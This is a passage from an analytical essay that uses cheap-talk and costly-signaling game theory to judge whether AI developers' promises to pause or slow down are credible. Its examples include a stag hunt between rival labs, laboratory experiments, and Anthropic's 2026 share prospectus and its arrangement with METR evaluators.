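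A company's claim that it would halt sooner over biological risk than over hacking is credible because the company has to accept a lower estimate of its caution about hacking. "We would halt sooner than our rivals would" involves no such tradeoff. The company gives up nothing when the inspector thinks less of its rivals, so this comparison is equivalent to simply claiming to be cautious.

### Regulators and investors listening at once

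In the cases so far, everyone who hears the company rewards it for seeming cautious. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study a sender facing two receivers who act separately. They show that the presence of one audience can make what the sender tells the other either more or less credible.

Suppose regulators reward a company they expect to halt, while investors pay less for its shares. The table shows what each type of company gains or loses if an audience is convinced that the company would halt, compared with being convinced that it would not.

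| Who is convinced | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators only | +3 | +3 |
| Investors only | −2 | −5 |
| Both | +1 | −2 |

The insincere company loses more with investors because it plans to keep building after a failed test and needs their money to do so.

In a private meeting with regulators, sincere and insincere companies both want to seem sincere, so a promise to halt carries no information. In a private meeting with investors, both want to seem insincere, so what they say about halting carries no information either. In public, a sincere company gains 1 by promising to halt, while an insincere one would lose 2 and so stays silent. Regulators can therefore tell the two types apart by whether a company makes the promise publicly.

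This works only if the regulators' reward lies between the two investor penalties, 2 and 5. If the reward were too generous, say 6, the insincere company would promise too, and regulators would learn nothing. If it were 1, neither company would promise.

Investors have no reason to believe a company that makes a promise in public and then tells them in private that it didn't mean it, because a sincere company would also want them to think it was insincere. Hard evidence could convince them. If an insincere company could show investors, and nobody else, contracts that make sense only if it never stops, it would keep the reward of 3 and lose nothing. Every type of company would then make the public promise.

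A second audience can also destroy information. Suppose now that the insincere company wants close supervision because it fears an accident, and that investors punish both types heavily.

| Who is convinced | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators only | +3 | −1 |
| Investors only | −4 | −4 |
| Both | −1 | −5 |

In private, only the sincere company tells regulators that it would halt, so they can believe the promise. In public, both types of company would lose by being believed, so neither makes the promise. In this case, regulators would do better to offer a confidential channel, provided that nothing leaks.

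When there are two types of company, and both types can be honest with each audience in private, they can also be honest in public, because the gains from telling the truth add up across audiences. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) finds that with three types, a company can convey information in private even though no public statement is credible. The company may need to group the types one way for regulators and another for investors, while a public message imposes a single grouping on both.

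Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. In the experiments in Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, senders conveyed more information in games with a separating equilibrium than in games where only babbling was possible. Adding a second audience also changed how senders communicated with the first.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had to address both audiences in 2026. It applied confidentially to sell shares to the public. Days later, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that the company's peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. In June, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow".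 In September its chief executive called for slower progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On October 26 the company published its prospectus for potential investors, a description of its business and risks known as an S-1 after the US government form.

Those buyers have an obvious reason to dislike a promise to halt. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the first amendment to the prospectus, filed on November 2. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and a halt would not by itself cancel the bills. Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*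 (2026), filed on November 17. If a promise to halt had lowered the price by 5 percent, the company would have raised about $3 billion less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing's business plan as centered on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On pacing, he finds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if no other company does, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

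Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company adds that its risk assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Work on the next model can continue during any of these measures, so none of them is a halt. Sharma suggests that investors ask which computing bills and customer obligations would remain during a 90-day delay, and whether anyone could impose one over the chief executive's objection.

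The first amendment added a statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". An investor could take this to mean that the business plan is working, while a regulator could take it to mean that the company is close to a danger sign it chose for itself. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

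All of this can be seen as a consistent position. The June statement made a slowdown depend on the agreement of others, months before investors could read the prospectus. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared the concern, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It told them on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose.

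Others think the company fits its message to each audience. Mowshowitz thinks that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and he notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) does begin "Concerns have been raised", whereas Amodei's essay says "We must slow the pace". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to anyone other than investors. The length of the warnings doesn't settle whether these critics are right, because companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

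The evidence suggests that the company keeps the substance of its statements consistent and adjusts the emphasis for each audience. The quoted passages don't contradict each other, and the company can't easily tell investors one thing and regulators another when both can read every document. It also faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. But all these statements, including the one in June, date from after the company had applied to sell shares, so they aren't evidence of what it would say without investors in mind.

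Consistency also doesn't make the position informative. If a company promises to slow down if everyone else does, the investor penalty from the first table is close to zero for both types, because the company would keep its position relative to competitors. The regulators' reward remains, so sincere and insincere companies would both make the promise.

Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone, if Mowshowitz has it right, is more informative, because it is unwelcome to regulators and a company willing to do so would be less likely to write it. An outsider should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that Anthropic would halt while its rivals kept going, but only modestly, because a company could refuse to slow down in general and still stop after failing a particular test.

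## When an announced plan is worth believing

A developer that announces a slowdown is talking to its competitors as well as to inspectors and investors. Competitors face the same choice, and each one's decision affects the others. A developer that slows down alone may lose its market, while a joint slowdown may make everyone safer without anyone falling behind. A rival that believes the announcement may slow down too, which can give the developer a reason to follow through.

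Game theorists apply two tests to an announced plan. The plan is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when the speaker intended to carry it out. As Baliga and Morris (2002) recount in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a self-committing plan is credible, and Robert Aumann replied in 1990 that the plan must also be self-signaling.

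### A stag hunt between two developers

Aumann's example is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. The same payoffs can describe two AI developers, here called Alder and Birch, each deciding whether to slow down. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Birch slows down | Birch keeps going |
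|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Alder keeps going | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A developer that slows down alone gets a payoff of 0, because it loses its customers and is still affected by whatever its rival builds. One that keeps going alone gains a lead but would have preferred a joint slowdown. If neither developer chooses at random, the game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone: both slow down or both keep going.

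If Alder thinks that Birch will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 9p to Alder and keeping going is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Alder should therefore slow down only if

$$9p>8p+7(1-p),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\tfrac{7}{8}$$

Now suppose Alder announces that it will slow down. If Birch believes this, it slows down too, because it gets 9 by slowing down and 8 by keeping going. Alder then faces the same payoffs and does best by keeping its word, so the plan is self-committing. But the plan is not self-signaling, because Alder would want Birch to believe the announcement even if it secretly meant to keep going. In that case, Alder would get 8 if Birch slowed down and 7 if not.

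Baliga and Morris put both tests into symbols. Let g(x, y) be Alder's payoff when it chooses x and Birch chooses y, and let b(x) be Birch's best reply to x. Action x is self-committing if

$$g(x,b(x))>g(x',b(x))\quad\text{for every other action }x'$$

and the game is self-signaling for Alder if

$$g(x,b(x))>g(x,y)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and every }y\neq b(x)$$

The second condition fails when x is "keep going". Birch's best reply is to keep going too, which gives Alder 7. Alder prefers the 8 it gets if Birch slows down.

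Alder may bluff if it doubts that Birch will believe its promise, even though it could get 9 by keeping its word to a rival that believed it. At even odds of being believed, slowing down is worth 4.5 to Alder and keeping going is worth 7.5. Alder therefore makes the promise in case it helps, then breaks it. Birch can follow this reasoning, so it has grounds to doubt the promise, which gives Alder more reason to bluff. Aumann concluded that the players learn nothing about what either will do from an agreement to cooperate in this game.

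The argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had helped develop a theory of how players choose between equilibria. Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that Harsanyi dropped the criterion that favors the equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone and kept only the one that favors the less risky equilibrium. In this example, the less risky equilibrium is the one in which both developers keep going.

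### What a lead is worth

A developer that keeps going alone gets a payoff of 8. If the other payoffs stay fixed, changing this one for both developers changes the kind of game they are in.

| Payoff for keeping going alone | Is "we will slow down" self-committing? | Is it self-signaling? | How sure a developer must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes | More than 70% |
| 8 | Yes | No | More than 87.5% |
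| 10 | No | No | No level is enough |

At 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Alder does better if it keeps going, whether Birch slows down (10 against 9) or not (7 against 0). It would therefore break a promise to slow down, though it would still like Birch to believe the promise. Birch has the same payoffs, so it would keep going even if it trusted Alder. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk cannot get players to cooperate in such a game.

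An outsider who wants to tell which game two developers are in has to compare what each would gain from a lead with the danger it thinks its own continued work would create. A lead is worth more if customers rarely switch suppliers or the leader can use its AI to speed up its own research, and less if the rival would soon notice and resume work. The danger matters only as far as the developer takes it seriously and expects to suffer from it. Managers who think that accidents happen to careless competitors may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if everyone else thinks they are in a stag hunt.

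The payoff for continuing alone could also fall below 7, for example if regulators or the public turned against the only developer that continued. A developer that meant to continue would then prefer its rival to continue too, so it would have no reason to promise to stop.

### When the rival's payoffs are private

Birch usually doesn't know which of these payoffs Alder has. Baliga and Morris study this problem with two firms deciding whether to invest in a new technology, and their reasoning also applies to the developers. Suppose Birch is known to have the stag-hunt payoffs. There is an 80 percent chance that Alder has them too, and a 20 percent chance that it is an unwilling developer that gets 10 for keeping going alone. Even if Alder always slowed down when it was willing, Birch would be only 80 percent sure of a slowdown, less than the 87.5 percent it needs. Both developers therefore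 keep going, although there is an 80 percent chance that both would have preferred a joint slowdown.

A promise from Alder doesn't help, because even an unwilling developer wants Birch to slow down. Baliga and Morris prove that one-sided talk then conveys nothing in any equilibrium if the listener has only two choices, even though the sender now has a choice to make too.

In their example, a firm's payoff changes by a small amount, positive or negative, whenever the other firm invests. If the change is −1, a firm that will not invest prefers that the other not invest either, so it admits that it will not, and a promise to invest becomes believable. If the change is +1, joint investment is worth more to both firms, but a firm that will not invest now has a reason to claim that it will, so the promise is no longer believable.

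This is good support for Aumann because it follows from ordinary equilibrium analysis, without any special assumption about which words people find credible. It does assume some chance that the speaker would never cooperate. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, drops that assumption and instead supposes that players share a language, so the listener either takes words at face value or ignores them. Alder then does at least as well by saying "We will slow down" as by sending any other message, whatever it plans to do. Birch hears the same words in every case and may still be optimistic or pessimistic. Lo shows that talk cannot guarantee a joint slowdown, but leaves open whether it makes one more likely.

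### Speaking before or after the decision

Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate. One reason, which goes back to Farrell's 1988 paper, is that Aumann's bluffer decides to keep going before choosing the most useful thing to say. If Alder instead speaks before deciding, it may expect Birch to believe its promise, and then it does best by keeping it.

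*Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) formalizes this. In its model, the listener believes a speaker whenever every message the speaker could have chosen would be true if believed. Before Alder has decided, both "we will slow down" and "we will keep going" meet this standard, since Birch's best reply to either gives Alder a reason to follow through. Birch therefore believes whatever Alder announces, and Alder announces a slowdown. After Alder has decided, the standard fails because if Alder had chosen to keep going, it would gain by claiming that it will slow down, so its announcement rules out none of the equilibria.

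The model's conclusion is partly built into its assumptions, since its listeners believe whatever they consistently can. Still, the model shows why it would be useful for Birch to find out when Alder's board made its decision. In the model, an announcement is more credible if the board has yet to decide, even though people tend to find a settled plan more reassuring than an open one. A developer that has already ordered the chips for its next model may have decided long before the press release.

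### Listeners who don't think it through

Real listeners may not reason as far as these models require. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) starts with the Allies' feint at Calais before the 1944 Normandy landings. His model includes both fully rational and less rational players. In some of the main cases, the rational players fool the others without being fooled themselves.

Unlike the Allies, who gained by deceiving their opponents, a developer in a stag hunt gains more from honesty. If Birch naively believes Alder's promise to slow down, Alder gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. A more sophisticated Birch that expects Alder to reason this way also slows down. But a small chance that Birch is credulous is not enough, because Alder does better by slowing down only if it thinks Birch is more than 87.5 percent likely to do the same.

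*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, studies how messages affect coordination using the level-k model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. It finds that in symmetric two-player, two-action games, one-way messages never reduce coordination on an equilibrium and sometimes increase it, although average payoffs can fall. Messages from both players help further in some games and do harm in others. Limited reasoning encourages deception when interests conflict more sharply. *Price competition, level-k theory and communication* (2008) finds that people in a price-setting experiment lie to fool opponents they believe think less far ahead.

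### What players did in the laboratory

Charness tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, most of them undergraduates. They played ten rounds, with partners reshuffled each time. In the main version, one member of each pair marked on paper which option they intended to choose. The partner read it, and then both chose. One set of payoffs used Aumann's numbers multiplied by ten, in pesetas.

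With those payoffs, the sender promised to cooperate in 89 of 90 cases, and both players cooperated in 77. Among pairs who could not send messages, both cooperated only 17 percent of the time. Senders kept 79 of their 89 promises, or 88.8 percent, just above the 87.5 percent needed for listeners to gain, on average, by believing them.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but did so in only 7 of those. Farrell and Rabin had suggested that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often act as if they want to cooperate when the other player does. These players mostly did not, so the high cooperation in the stag hunt probably came more from its payoffs than from a general habit of honesty.

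In another version of the stag hunt, with slightly different payoffs, senders chose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew this. Senders still promised cooperation 82 percent of the time, but they had chosen it in only 57 percent of those cases. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two almost never did, and two were mixed. This fits Farrell's point about timing, but the groups differed so widely that the order of moves did not determine the outcome.

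Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had obtained much less encouraging results in Manchester. Their 160 subjects in the main sessions played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. Some sessions used a stag hunt in which the cautious choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a cautious player had no reason to mislead the partner. Others used payoffs like Aumann's, in which the cautious choice paid 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 otherwise.

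| Experiment | Who sends messages | Both cooperate without messages | Both cooperate with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, Aumann's payoffs | One player, before choosing | 17% | 86% |
| Charness, similar payoffs | One player, after choosing | 13% | 38% |
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to bluff | Both players, before choosing | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, reason to bluff | Both players, before choosing | 5.5% | 18.5% |

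When both players announced cooperation, both followed through in 137 of 148 cases if they had no reason to bluff, but in only 32 of 130 if they had one. Both versions of the game used the same laboratory and method of sending messages, so this is the best experimental evidence for Aumann's argument. The comparison is imperfect because the payoffs that gave players a reason to bluff also raised the confidence a player needed before cooperating, from 80 to 87.5 percent. Without messages, though, people behaved much the same in both versions.

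Charness tested the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with written messages from one player, and both players cooperated 84 percent of the time, so the payoffs don't explain why the Barcelona and Manchester results differ. The remaining possible explanations are the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of computers, and what each group of students expected of the others. Two-way messages sometimes work better than one-way messages. In an earlier American experiment that Charness describes, which used the safe 800 payoff, both players cooperated 53 percent of the time after one-way messages and 90 percent after two-way messages.

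Expectations may account for much of the gap, though neither experiment isolates them. A player does better by cooperating only when more than 87.5 percent confident that the other player will too, so a few early betrayals can make caution the better choice for everyone who sees them. Their caution then disappoints players who did cooperate. Two groups with slightly different initial trust could end up cooperating at very different rates.

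AI developers announce their plans in public, often several at a time, which is closer to the Manchester experiment. They may also have decided before they speak, as in the version of Charness's experiment where trust broke down in some groups. But they know their rivals and meet them again, while the students played with strangers.

Players may not send a message even when it would be fully credible. Clark and colleagues ran a stag hunt that passed both tests, in which players earned 1,000 each if both cooperated and 900 each if both played safe. Players announced cooperation only about half the time and settled on the safe outcome. Two developers that are nearly content with the race may likewise never propose a slowdown, even if each would believe the other.

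### "We will if they will"

An honest developer that promises unconditionally to slow down risks the payoff of 0. Alder can avoid this risk by promising to slow down if Birch does, provided Alder can see what Birch does before losing much. A developer that is only 60 percent sure its rival will slow down could not sensibly slow down on trust, but it could sincerely make the conditional promise. Anthropic has taken a conditional position of this kind, supporting most pacing measures only if the whole industry adopts them.

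If neither developer can observe the other, two such promises are circular, because neither is broken whether both developers slow down or both keep going. Each developer still has to be more than 87.5 percent sure that the other will slow down before it does so itself, and a developer unwilling to slow down can make the same promise and lose nothing by it.

Making a plan conditional on what the other side says, rather than on what it does, can sometimes help. In an example adapted from Baliga and Morris, slowing down brings each of two developers 100 if both do it and nothing if only one does. It also lowers an eager developer's payoff by 10, a hesitant one's by 90 and an unwilling one's by 110. Each developer gains a further 1 whenever its rival slows down. Half of all developers are eager, a third are hesitant and a sixth are unwilling. A hesitant developer slows down only if it is at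 least 90 percent sure that its rival will too. Without talk it never does, because at most five in six rivals would slow down.

Now both developers speak at the same time. Hesitant developers use one phrase, eager and unwilling ones use another, and a developer considers slowing down only if the phrases match. Two hesitant developers recognize each other this way, and both slow down. An unwilling developer has no reason to imitate them, because it can get its rival to slow down half the time with its own phrase but only a third of the time with the hesitant one. The arrangement fails if hesitant developers outnumber eager ones, because unwilling developers would then switch to the hesitant phrase.

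Being able to check what a rival does is a more reliable solution. In the stag hunt with known payoffs, Birch prefers to slow down once it sees that Alder has, so Alder can safely go first. Alder also no longer gains from bluffing, because Birch ignores the promise and waits for the slowdown. If Alder is unsure of Birch's payoffs, it can start with a short slowdown and see whether Birch joins, which limits its loss if Birch doesn't.

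In a prisoner's dilemma, a single look at what a rival is doing is not enough, because a developer that sees its rival slow down would rather keep going. Farrell and Rabin discuss the similar case of two firms that could both earn more by producing less. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," meaning that both will restrict output until one cheats, and then both will produce freely again. This plan is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. It is not normally self-signaling, because a firm that intends to cheat would also like its rival to cut back for a while. It could become self-signaling if the breakdown left the cheating firm worse off than if the two had never cooperated. Antitrust law discourages such conversations between competitors, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports that caution.

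How quickly a rival must detect cheating follows from the payoffs. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which going on alone pays 10, and treat all the payoffs as monthly. Each month there is a 10 percent chance that the race ends for some outside reason. If Alder cheats and Birch needs k months to notice, Alder gains 1 a month until then and loses 2 a month afterwards, when both are racing again. Cheating does not pay as long as

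$$0.9^k\geq\frac{1}{1+2}$$

which allows Birch up to 10 whole months to notice. If going on alone pays 13, Alder gains 4 a month by cheating, the right-hand side becomes 4/6, and Birch has only 3 months. Suppose rivals learn of a secret training run only when the finished model appears six months later. The conditional promise can then hold when the lead is worth 10 a month, but not when it is worth 13. In that case Birch would need earlier evidence, such as access to records of how Alder uses its computers.

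A promise that depends on "everyone" slowing down is harder still to rely on. One holdout may be enough to spoil the slowdown. If so, a developer with four rivals that decide independently must be about 97 percent sure of each to be 87.5 percent sure that all four will slow down. Inspectors would also have to watch all five companies, including any that never made a promise.

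## Statements and acts that cost something

When words alone don't persuade outsiders that a company would halt, the company can try an expensive act, such as paying for an audit, postponing a product or signing a contract that fines it for breaking its word. A costly signal is an act or statement whose cost a sincere sender can bear and an insincere one can't. The difference between what the signal costs each type of sender matters more than the size of the cost.

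### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained why employers might pay educated workers more even if their education taught them nothing useful. In his example, able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Only able workers get the education, because it raises pay by 1 and costs them 0.75, while it would cost less able workers 1.5. The employers' rule therefore sorts workers correctly.

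For a company, let B be the gain from convincing the inspector that it would halt, and let c be the cost of the act, with S for a sincere company and I for an insincere one. The act separates the two types if

$$c_S<B<c_I$$

Suppose the company offers to let the inspector read its internal messages about safety tests. This costs a sincere company 2 in staff time and lost privacy. It costs an insincere one 6, because the messages may show that the managers plan to ignore a bad result. If lighter supervision is worth 4, only the sincere company makes the offer. If it is worth 7, both do, and the inspector learns nothing from the offer. A $10 million donation to a safety charity wouldn't help the inspector tell the two types apart either, because it costs both the same.

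Signaling can also leave sincere senders worse off. If half the workers in Spence's model are able and nobody can study, employers pay everyone the average productivity, 1.5. When education is available, an able worker earns 2 but keeps 1.25 after paying for it.

### Paying now and paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can make a threat or promise costly. It can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whether or not it later fights. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it suffers only if it backs down. Tying its hands gives the government a new reason to follow through. A sunk cost can reveal what the government is like, but it adds no such reason, because the money is already spent by the time the government has to act.

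Let L be what a company would lose by halting after a failed test, and let k be the penalty for breaking a promise to halt, which might come from a contract, a court or customers' later distrust. Without a promise, the company carries on whenever L is positive. After a promise, it compares the two losses and halts if

$$L<k$$

The promise therefore changes what companies with an L between 0 and k will do. Before making it, a company also considers how likely the trigger is. Suppose L is evenly spread between 0 and 100 across companies, and the test has a 10 percent chance of failing. A promise is worth 3 to the company now if the inspector fully believes it, and 1.5 if she thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being kept.

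With a penalty of 20, a bluffing company expects to pay 10 percent of 20, or 2. If the inspector believed every promise, all the bluffers would promise, since they would gain 3 and expect to pay only 2. So her trust falls until a promise is worth only 2, which happens when two thirds of promises are sincere. The same calculation for other penalties gives the following results.

| Penalty k | Companies that promise | Promises they would keep |
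|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | One third |
| 20 | 30% | Two thirds |
| 30 or more | 30% | All |

In this example, as the penalty rises, companies that would halt replace bluffers among those that promise, and the total number of companies promising stays the same. The penalty has to reach 30 to deter all bluffing, because a 10 percent chance of paying 30 cancels the gain of 3.

The expected penalty for bluffing is smaller when the trigger is rarer. If the test has only a 1 percent chance of failing and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 0.2. Every company then promises to halt, but only one in five would do so if the test failed. The inspector therefore can't tell from a promise which kind of company she is dealing with, though the penalty still gives that one in five a reason to halt.

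In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, because they choose how large a cost to create and a determined leader can choose one too large for others to imitate. A company cannot choose the size of a penalty set by statute. Fearon also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. The corresponding danger for an AI developer is that a badly drafted trigger forces it to halt without good reason.

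A company can also tie its hands in ways that make it harder to stop. Anthropic would still owe its computing bills during a halt, which raises L, so any given penalty is less likely to make the company stop.

### Burning money

The donation to charity told the receiver nothing because both types paid the same and gained the same from being believed. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) shows that spending that costs every type the same can still be informative if the types gain different amounts from being believed. Economists call such spending burned money because its only purpose is to impress the receiver.

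Burning money works for the company from the interval calculations, which wants the inspector's estimate to be 0.05 above its true θ. Suppose she believes that a company burns 0.1 × θ, measured in the same units as its losses from a wrong estimate. If the company burns an extra 0.1x, where x is small, her estimate rises from θ to θ + x. That increase is worth 0.1x to the company, the same amount it burned, so it has no reason to overstate θ. Each company therefore reveals its θ exactly, which it could never do with words alone.

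The company burns 0.05 on average to achieve this precision. Its total expected loss is 0.0525, about three times the 0.018 it loses when it simply reports "low", "medium" or "high".

A cheaper arrangement uses words for the lower grades and money only at the top. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and proved a corrected version that allows this. In the example, companies with a θ below 0.467 still say "low" or "medium" and burn nothing. A company above that point burns between 0.044 and 0.098, and the exact sum reveals its θ, which the word "high" would leave vague. Kartik also proves that as the most a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk, so token spending adds little.

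Burning money helps a company much less when its motives are transparent, meaning that it always wants the highest possible estimate. Every type then gains the same amount from a higher estimate, so if a payment is worthwhile for one type, it is worthwhile for all of them. The types can behave differently only if the payment exactly cancels the gain, and then even a sincere company is no better off for having paid.

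### When lying has a price

A false statement can itself be costly. The speaker may have to fabricate supporting documents, face a fine if an auditor finds the lie, or dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model and assumes that it rises faster than the size of the lie.

Suppose the cost is the square of the overstatement, so that a company with a θ of 0.60 loses 0.01 by claiming 0.70. In the cheap-talk version, the company kept inflating its figures as the inspector discounted them. Here, when the overstatement is e, raising the claim slightly costs 2e per unit and gains 2b per unit of extra trust, so the company stops inflating when e equals b. With a bias b of 0.05, most companies overstate by about 5 points. The company at 0.60 announces 65 percent, and the inspector subtracts 5 points and correctly infers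 60 percent.

Nobody is fooled, but the company can't stop exaggerating. If it honestly announced 60 percent, she would take it for a company at 55.

Companies near the top of the scale have no room left to exaggerate, so every company with a θ above about 0.93 claims to be certain, and the inspector estimates 0.97 for all of them. If companies lost only a quarter as much by lying, the usual overstatement would be about 20 points and the top fifth of companies would all claim certainty. So the less a developer loses by lying, the less an outsider can learn from its claim that it would definitely halt.

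Even very small lying costs can matter. In an earlier version of the model, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004), the sender files a report that is slightly costly to falsify and also sends a cheap-talk message. Using a strict refinement, Kartik finds that babbling survives only if the cheap-talk game has no informative equilibrium.

These results assume that someone could, in principle, compare the claim with the truth, which is easy for last year's revenue but hard for the odds of a halt. If a developer announces a 65 percent chance that it will halt after a failed test and then carries on, it had already given that outcome a 35 percent chance. Only an internal document with a much lower figure for a halt would expose the lie, so the lying cost depends on who can read the company's files.

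### Costly signals in AI and in experiments

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these ideas to AI. It uses the four kinds of cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021), which adds two to Fearon's pair. The examples below come from *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
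|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens later | Building test facilities |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public policy commitment |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once, but later actions can recover some of it | Research into more interpretable models |

Imbrie and colleagues discuss Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude chatbot in 2022. They see its choice to wait until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a sign that it was willing to avoid a rush to market. Waiting cost Anthropic a chance at early customers, but a company with doubts about its product, or without the computing power to serve millions of users, might also have waited. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out, so her praise for a competitor was at least not self-serving.

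Experimental evidence on costly signals comes mostly from foreign policy. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave members of Israel's parliament descriptions of an international dispute. Both public threats and troop mobilizations made them see the other country as more determined, and members of the public reacted the same way. The politicians differed widely in how much they believed the signals, depending on their views on foreign policy rather than their experience. The crisis was hypothetical and participants faced no penalty for being wrong, but the results suggest that the same costly act by an AI developer will persuade some regulators much more than others.

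### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not its competitors did the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

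Anthropic has acted on this. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). For Anthropic, that is about 0.3 percent of revenue at its third-quarter rate. On October 15 it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

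The money and desks would cost an insincere company no more than a sincere one. The risk of an unwelcome finding could distinguish the two, and that risk depends on who controls publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was conducted under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although it removed nothing. An insincere company could safely have accepted those terms. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them.

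METR published its first results under this arrangement on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public report put the speed-up in the company's research at less than a factor of two. The private version called a factor of two or more plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The gap is small, but discrepancies like this make inflated claims costly.

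METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

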